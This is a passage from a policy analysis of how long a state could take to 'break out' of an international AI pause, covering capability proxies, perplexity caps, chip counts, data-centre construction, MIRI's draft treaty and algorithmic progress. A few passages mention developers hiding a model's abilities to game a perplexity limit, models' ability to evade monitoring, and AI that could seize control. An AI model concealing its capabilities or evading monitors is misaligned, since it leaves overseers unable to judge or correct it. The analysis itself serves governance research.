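One option is to measure breakout time to a fixed capability, regardless of what anyone else has. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines slowing AI development by when developers produce AIs "above a specified capability level". But a government that has paused its own program may care more about how soon a rival could catch up.

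A country that breaks out may match the leader years before it can automate AI research. Suppose countries A and B have both paused, with B six months behind A. At the pace both kept before the pause, A would need three more years to automate AI research. If B breaks out and resumes that pace, it will match A in six months and automate AI research in three and a half years. If A had paused later, three months short of automating AI research, and B were still six months behind, B would need six months to match A and nine months to automate AI research.

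Whether three and a half years would reassure A depends on what A fears. That figure matters if A fears a system that nobody can control, but if A fears losing a military or economic lead, it has six months before B catches up. B may not even have to break the agreement to do so, because a pause with one ceiling for everybody lets B advance to A's level. A would then lose its lead while B was still three years from automated research. Two terms would make this clearer: "breakout time" for the time to a fixed capability, and "catch-up time" for the time to the level of a leader that has stopped.

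OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Such limits may suit a policy for companies, but they would make breakout time harder to estimate, because an estimator would have to forecast people's abilities as well as the program's.

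Defining breakout as reaching a fixed capability still requires choosing the capability. The September proposal describes the danger first as AI that could seize control from humans or help individuals carry out mass-casualty attacks, and later as fully automated AI research or help with biological weapons. If any of these counts as breakout, the estimate has to measure the time to whichever comes first. Help with biological weapons seems a poor endpoint for a national program, because a state with its own laboratories depends less on AI to make them. Automated research is a better endpoint because it would probably come before AI that could seize control, and progress after it might be too fast for a rival to follow. Breakout estimates for Iran similarly stopped at fissile material, before the bomb, because the later steps were harder to observe.

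### Computing power and test scores

Inspectors cannot measure automated research directly, so anyone estimating breakout time needs a proxy that they can measure. The 25 kg of U-235 used in nuclear breakout estimates was partly a convention, but it served well because it stayed the same regardless of who enriched the uranium or how.

The total FLOP of a training run looks most like a mass of uranium, since it is a count of physical operations. Draft treaties often use it, and Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026) covers the FLOP limits in eight proposals. Its weakness is that developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of FLOP. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimated that the cost of a given level of AI intelligence was falling about fortyfold a year. At that rate, the uranium needed for a bomb would fall from 25 kg to about 600 grams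 in a year. The FLOP required for a given capability is also falling, though it may be falling more slowly than cost, which also reflects cheaper hardware.

A limit on training compute can miss the models it is meant to catch. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. About 29,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% utilization, could do 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

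An estimator can correct for better methods by stating the endpoint in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a capability takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods and new methods halve that requirement, the endpoint stays at 10^27 in effective compute, but the program needs only 5 × 10^26 physical FLOP to reach it. The estimator must then also judge how good the program's methods are, which is harder for a rival to do from outside than counting chips.

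Performance tests come closer to measuring what people worry about, but each test covers only a limited range of ability. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting results. An agreement that used an MMLU score as its endpoint would have needed a new endpoint within a few years.

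Researchers can get around this by combining many tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index on which OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, a gain of about a point a month. Its range for GPT-5.2 Pro is 153.0 to 157.2. At that pace, a program's current position is uncertain by about two months either way, even before forecasting its progress. It is also easy to build a different version of the index. The online reference entry *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic built its own from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Two governments would have to agree first on the tests, then on a score, and then on which score corresponds to automated research.

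A panel of experts could also decide when a program has crossed the line, using tests and data on investment and the economy. That could work for triggering a pause. Estimating breakout time is harder, because the panel would have to predict how long a program still below the line would take to cross it.

### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI put forward a different yardstick. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and perplexity measures how well it does so. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, or token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

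loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Better prediction lowers both numbers.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. Constantin reports that OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Altman and Brockman took up the measure eight days later in their essay calling for limits relative to people, but they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Neither essay included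 a breakout time, but an agreement that used perplexity to cap AI could also use it to measure how far a program was from a threshold.

Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP because it reflects better pretraining methods as well as additional chips. It is also unusually predictable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts in his 4 December reply to Pachocki that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Particular abilities are not predictable in this way, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

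Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal capability score. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss.

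| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz points out that the company's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training.

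Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. A perplexity limit forbids scores that are too good, so a developer who wants to cheat has to make a strong model look weak. Changes to the training method can worsen the loss without weakening the model, and they require almost no extra resources. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model could be capable without using the letter Z, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test passage makes its perplexity infinite. Larsen and colleagues expect competent auditors to catch such a crude trick by reading the training code and data, and by training the model further to reveal abilities the developer has hidden. Subtler changes might be hard even to classify as cheating. In a breakout estimate, a successful trick would make the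 program look further from the threshold than it was.

The third objection is that a cap covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of rules, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that it misses advances outside pretraining. That gap may make perplexity unusable as a breakout clock. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a program could reach the threshold with no change in its perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models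 improve*, Ivanov estimated that when perplexity stayed the same, open-weight reasoning models' scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for closed models under a cap. If it did, and the frontier otherwise gained a point a month, a program ten points below the threshold would reach it in about 19 months without breaking the cap.

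Converting a program's score into a breakout time requires assuming a rate of progress, even if the score is honest and complete. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes those losses as falling from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A program 0.05 above a threshold would need 27 months to reach it at the earlier rate and about four months at the later one. Part of the change could be an artifact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small.

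Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closest to the endpoint that matters here and would show the change in speed that a straight-line forecast misses. But measuring it requires access to a developer's staff and internal records, and measuring perplexity requires access to the model. A state breaking out would allow neither, so its rival would have to rely mainly on what it could still observe or had counted beforehand, above all the number of chips.

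## How much computing power a breakout could draw on

Chips are an AI program's closest equivalent to centrifuges. Inspectors can count them, and large numbers are hard to hide because they fill whole buildings and use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computers can draw about 1,037 MW, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI often infers such figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Iranian and US figures for the output of one IR-1 centrifuge differed by a similar factor. A national total is less certain than the figure for one large site because Epoch AI's public database covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

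New chips should be easier to track than new centrifuges. *AI breakout time*, the September 2026 proposal for a pause, points out that Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers all make centrifuge parts, while a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML produces about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each.

The comparison is weaker here because chips can switch tasks more easily than centrifuges. The standard estimate assumed that Iran would switch all its centrifuges from making reactor fuel to making bomb material, but to do so efficiently, Iran would have had to rearrange its cascades. Chips that answer customers' questions by day can train a new model the same night. The Chinese developer DeepSeek works this way, according to its own description in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. It uses all its machines to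 serve customers at peak hours, then moves some to research and training when demand falls.

### Moving chips from customers to research

Some plans for slowing AI development would let companies keep their chips but restrict how they use them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for outside auditors to check. The main quantity is the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, which includes training stronger models, testing better methods, preparing data, and running the AI systems that help with this work. In their example, an unrestricted company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, while a restricted one uses 20% for that research and 51% for serving customers. If the restricted company returned to full speed, its research compute would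 rise 3.3-fold (66/20).

Dean and Larsen made up these figures as an illustration, but the 66% is realistic. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on serving customers. Research of all kinds, including training, therefore took about 60% of the combined spending. Raising the research share from 20% back to 60% would triple research compute.

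A stricter limit makes the jump larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest giving at least 70% of compute to customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. Going from 5% back to 66% is a 13-fold increase. They assume the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, in which case the increase is less than sevenfold.

A larger multiple does not mean a shorter breakout. Suppose that a program is 12 months from the threshold at full speed, and that its progress is proportional to its research compute. It would take 40 months to reach the threshold under the 20% limit and 13 years under a 5% limit. But if it broke out today, it would need 12 months in either case, because it would return the same chips to research. A limit on how companies use their chips therefore delays the day when a compliant program reaches the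 threshold, but adds almost nothing to breakout time.

Breakout could be even faster than the old full speed, since a government in a hurry could stop serving customers and put every chip on research. The program would then have five times the research compute it had under the 20% limit and one and a half times what it had before the limit. On the same assumption, the 12 months would shrink to eight.

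The government could also take over chips from other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute that year, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). In principle, the US government could have given one program at least five times the compute that OpenAI had. China has less to draw on. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee.

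Chips scattered across many sites are awkward to use for training one large model, but most research doesn't need them in one place. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Frontier companies spend heavily on experiments to test ideas, and they can run many of these separately. One big site is more than enough for a single training run. Colossus 2 has a peak speed of 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips do fastest. It would carry out 10^26 FLOP in about 25 hours at half that speed, or in about five days at a tenth of it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect. More chips would therefore help a breakout mainly by letting researchers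 try more ideas at once.

How fast a program could make the switch depends on who controls the chips. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google also serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may be unable to move that capacity to research. A government could order the cloud companies to hand it over, and the main cost would be lost business. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a new 100 MW data centre earns nearly $200 million a month, so diverting a gigawatt would cost nearly $2 billion a month. That is unlikely to deter a state that expects a decisive advantage within a year.

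### Chips that a pause keeps idle

A stricter pause might leave some chips idle. In the full pause that Lifland and colleagues describe, companies would have to idle any chips they were not using to serve customers. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on each company's total research compute, which could also leave chips idle if customers did not want them. Even without restrictions, 7% of chips are idle in Dean and Larsen's example, counting spares, breakdowns and racks not yet in use. Using all of those chips for research would raise an unrestricted company's research compute by about a tenth.

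How much idle chips could add to a breakout depends on how quickly their owner could bring them back into use, as with the 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges that Iran had to put in storage. Chips that inspectors have switched off in their racks could presumably restart within days, but chips in a warehouse would need a building with power, cooling and fast connections. Epoch AI assumes by default that a new data centre opens 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. A state with an empty hall ready for its stored chips might need less time. An agreement that counts on storage to lengthen breakout time should therefore keep the chips away from any building that could run them.

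Storing chips is also expensive. Owners would forgo nearly $2 billion a month in revenue for each idle gigawatt, at the prices Phillips-Robins and colleagues use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of computing hardware at $30 billion a gigawatt, so the lost revenue would equal the cost of the hardware in about 15 months. Owners would press hard to return the chips to serving customers, and chips in service would be available for a breakout within hours.

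### Building new data centres

Building data centres from scratch is the slowest way to add compute. The fastest frontier data centre to date took around four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12, according to Epoch AI data cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

The four-month record is a poor guide to building a gigawatt site. Elon Musk's company xAI set it with Colossus 1, also in Memphis, which it built in 122 days, according to OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that xAI used a former Electrolux factory, so it did not have to put up the building. In September 2024 the site had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's count, and Colossus 2 now has eleven times as much. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, performs about 10^15 operations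 a second. The construction record of Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives a better idea of what building a gigawatt site takes.

| Date | Months since land clearing began | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2025 | About 8 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | About 13 | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | About 15.5 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |

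The site, including cooling and other equipment, had passed a gigawatt by June 2026. That took three and a half months longer than the fastest plan, even though the company sped up the work by installing its own gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi.

Most projects are slower. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the typical time from approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, took 13 months to switch on its first 147 MW. Much of the delay comes from permits and queues for grid connections, which a determined government could override, so the fastest projects are a better guide to a breakout than typical ones. Even so, each tenfold increase in the scale of compute makes projects take longer, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling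 will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

A site that a state started building only after deciding to break out would contribute little to a one-year breakout. If it were built as fast as Colossus 2, it would have 278,000 H100-equivalents running for the last four months of the year. Those four months would provide about 9% of the computing that the finished site could do in a year. New sites would contribute much more over the two to three years that *AI breakout time* recommends as a target.

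A state could shorten the wait by building data halls and power plants in advance and leaving them unused. An agreement that counts chips but not buildings would allow this. Judging by Colossus 1, the state could then have a large data centre running in about four months if it had the chips. The chips would have to come from a secret store, a stock that inspectors had allowed, or factories that could make new ones.

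### MIRI's limits on compute

The most detailed attempt to restrict all of this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop anyone building superintelligence until it can be done safely.

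The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The 10^24 limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times as much compute.

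To enforce these limits, the draft covers every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Within 120 days, each government would have to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and give the coalition's technical body a list of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. The cut-off is based on the training limits, since a cluster small enough to go unmonitored would be too slow to exceed the main training limit in a reasonable time. The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to Colossus 2.

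| Training run | What the draft requires above this size | Time on 16 H100s | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 9 seconds |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of existing models | 73 days | 1.5 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training at all | 2 years | 15 minutes |

No real training run would use a million chips with perfect efficiency, but even one that ran a hundred times slower than the ideal would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a day. The limits therefore protect well against small unmonitored clusters but do very little to stop a government that expels the inspectors from its largest data centre. They could still lengthen that government's breakout by keeping new models weak, which would leave it more progress to make. This benefit is reduced because the draft leaves existing models in place, and the government could start from those.

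The coalition could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth, to prevent a stockpile that would speed up a breakout. It could order owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. It could also require slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training AI models needs much faster connections than running them for customers, so a state would have to rewire its data centres before it could train on them. This would delay a breakout somewhat, but chips with slow connections could still run AI systems that do research.

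The draft also describes future devices on the chips that would let the coalition's executive council turn them off remotely. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. A larger problem is that the United States and China would be the council's first members and its decisions require consensus, so either could apparently block an order to disable its own chips. Finke mentions an alternative in which the signatories would collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could stop development by withholding its key. That would be a much better safeguard against breakout, if engineers could make it work and governments would accept depending on each other in this way.

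Notice periods offer weaker protection because they bind only states that choose to leave legally. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' warning before a state withdraws, and during that time the others may act to remove its capacity to build superintelligence. Finke recommends only four months, so that members could respond if an outsider acquired enough chips and began building a frontier data centre. Finke takes the four months from the construction time of Colossus 1. Judging by Colossus 2, members would probably have longer if the outsider needed a gigawatt of power.

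### The price of a longer breakout

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in existence may make breakout time too short. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They would still keep the chips, because they value what existing AI can do and think that inspectors could track the hardware and verify its use. That trade-off is reasonable, but it relies on other governments noticing a breakout and stopping it in time, since verification doesn't slow the breakout itself.

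Destroying part of the chip stock would slow a breakout. The next table covers the earlier example of a program that was 12 months from the threshold at its old full speed, when two thirds of its compute went to research, and assumes that it now uses every remaining chip for research. The first estimate treats progress as proportional to compute. The second assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of progress.

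| Share of chips left | Breakout time if progress is proportional to compute | Breakout time if four times the compute doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 months | 10 months |
| Half | 16 months | 14 months |
| One tenth | 79 months | 31 months |

Halving the stock would raise this program's breakout time above the one-year standard under either assumption. Raising it to three years would require cutting the stock by more than three quarters under the first assumption and by more than nine tenths under the second.

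Cuts like these would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. At $30 billion a gigawatt, destroying ten gigawatts would write off about $300 billion of hardware. Customers would also lose services worth up to $20 billion a month at current prices, though prices for the remaining capacity would rise and owners would recover some of the loss. Moving chips from research to customers costs far less and brings in revenue, so it is the easier policy to adopt, but it also leaves the most compute ready for a breakout.

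Destroying a state's AI chips would be expensive, but it would cause a longer delay than the same measure would in Iran. In Sharp's model of the Iranian program, removing every centrifuge and all the enriched uranium added only about two months to breakout time, because Iran could install new machines so quickly. AI chips would be much harder to replace. Making them requires ASML's machines or substitutes, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. But China has an emerging supply chain of its own, so the delay would also depend on limiting chip production there.

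## How fast better algorithms and automated research could close the gap

A program with a fixed stock of chips gets closer to the threshold every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Researchers measure this progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how the compute needed to reach it changes from year to year. The most widely used estimate, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024, covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute required for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). A requirement that halves every h months falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) in a year, so the central estimate is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

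Writers on AI agreements usually round this to three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, uses that figure and calculates that a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. Two other measures in *Efficiency vs Capability* have similar central values.

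| What researchers held fixed | Yearly improvement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of language models after pretraining | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Score of open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a science test (cost of running them, adjusted for cheaper hardware) | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |

The ranges matter more here than the agreement among central estimates. At the central rate for language models, a program with a tenth of the compute it needs would have to wait 28 months for better methods to make up the difference. The wait would be 15 months at the fast end of the range and about four years at the slow end. Prices for a given capability fall much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test, but that decline also reflects cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions and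 extra training that makes models cheaper to run.

The estimates are imprecise partly because few models can be compared cleanly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure both the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute. Capability at fixed compute rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's scale, with a median of about 0.4. The paper also warns that a careless version of the method could turn a fivefold compute saving between two models released a month apart into a 5^12-fold improvement a year, or about 240 million-fold.

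### Whether the gains depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two changes rather than a steady stream of discoveries. Developers replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind current language models, and later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. Since the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year in this period, some of the apparent progress over time may have come from training at a larger scale. The threefold yearly fall might therefore not continue if the supply of chips were restricted.

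If that is right, a pause that stopped the growth of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress, and a small secret program would gain less than threefold a year. The slowdown would help less against open breakout, because a government that resumed training in its largest data centres would return to the scale at which the methods help. It could also use any methods that researchers had found during the pause but could test only on small models.

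The paper's evidence ends in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so neither the threefold estimate nor this objection to it covers the gains from that stage of training. A cautious estimator would therefore keep the full range of two to six for a large declared program and might use a lower figure for a hidden one.

### Ideas leave no stockpile

Inspectors could weigh Iran's enriched uranium and make the country export the surplus, but a government can keep a better training method for years without outsiders noticing, because the method may be a few pages of code or something an engineer remembers. Researchers may also discover it legally, while making a permitted model cheaper to run, and then use it in a forbidden training run. Lorica notes a similar worry at Anthropic, that laboratories held back by a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding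 better ways to train.

OpenAI's recent history may show how a backlog of unused research looks to outsiders. The company's pretraining loss improved slowly for years, then began to fall much faster in early 2026, and gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept working. On this account, it then applied the methods they had accumulated, together with compute it had not yet used for pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the resulting model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw treats this explanation as the default hypothesis but does not claim to know that it is true. A program under a pause could build up the same kind of backlog, and its rival would see slow progress until the breakout began.

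MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, tries to deal with this by prohibiting research that advances AI towards superintelligence. It would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. These methods might expose a large organised effort, but they cannot produce a measure comparable to a count of centrifuges. The line between allowed and forbidden research is also hard to draw. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI argues for building an automated AI researcher partly because it could also work on safety. An agreement that allowed such a system for safety research would leave a state with the tool it needed to speed up a breakout.

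### How long a task AI can finish

The speed of algorithmic progress depends on how much research people and machines do, so the next question for a breakout estimate is how much of that research AI can take over. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled humans take over tasks that a model completes half the time. They paid people with relevant expertise to attempt a large set of mostly software tasks, recorded how long each task took, and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then fitted a curve of this form to each model's results:

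probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The horizon measures difficulty in human time, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in far less than ten hours, but it will fail half of such tasks.

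In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI models can manage was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At the same pace, they would reach a full working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months.

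The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. Better data will be expensive. Two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks*.

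A larger doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to real research. Models did worse on METR's tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A computer can't check the choice of a research direction in the same way, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

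OpenAI's internal records suggest a much shorter horizon on everyday work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of about three hours at a success rate of about half, a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a wider gap when models have to succeed 80% of the time. By that standard, the horizon inside OpenAI was about 12 minutes, while an extrapolation from the same model's test scores gave a horizon 33 times as long. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations implied.

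Part of the difference comes from the tasks. METR's tasks all have clear instructions, while some of the jobs researchers hand to an agent may be impossible for anyone, one of the objections Naam answers. But research inside a program consists of real jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's trend is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at the technical parts of research, but weaker evidence about how soon AI could run a whole program.

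### The feedback loop

Better models can speed up the research that produces their successors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which raises total research effort, which improves the next model. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the strength of each stage. A standard economic growth model can express each stage's strength as one number.

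Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that A doubles when the compute needed for a given capability halves. Let E be research effort, which combines labour L with compute for experiments C:

growth rate of A = k × E / A^(1/r)

E = L^a × C^(1−a)

The constant k only sets the units. The number r measures the returns to research: each doubling of all the effort spent so far doubles A r times. Dividing by A^(1/r) reflects the fact that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The weight a, between 0 and 1, shows how far labour can raise effort without more compute. Finally, suppose AI does all the research labour, and each doubling of A doubles that labour s times. If compute stays fixed, then:

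growth rate of A is proportional to A^(as − 1/r)

Progress speeds up if a × s × r is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. At exactly 1, it continues at a constant rate.

Past growth gives a rough value for r. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of A divided by that of E. Efficiency grew by 0.99 a year on this scale, according to the estimate from 231 models. The growth of effort is much less certain. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites one figure of about 140% a year for headcount at AI laboratories and another of 23% for research and engineering staff across the sector. Training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and compute for experiments may have grown at a similar rate. The table shows what each figure for effort implies for a program that needs a tenfold gain in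 efficiency, starts at the historical pace and has a fixed supply of chips, assuming that s is 1. At a constant pace, the gain would take 28 months.

| What counts as research effort | r | a × s × r | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only, growing 23% a year | 4.8 | 4.8 | 13 months |
| Staff only, growing 140% a year | 1.1 | 1.1 | 25 months |
| Staff (23%) and compute, weighted equally | 1.1 | 0.55 | 47 months |
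| Staff (140%) and compute, weighted equally | 0.8 | 0.4 | 75 months |

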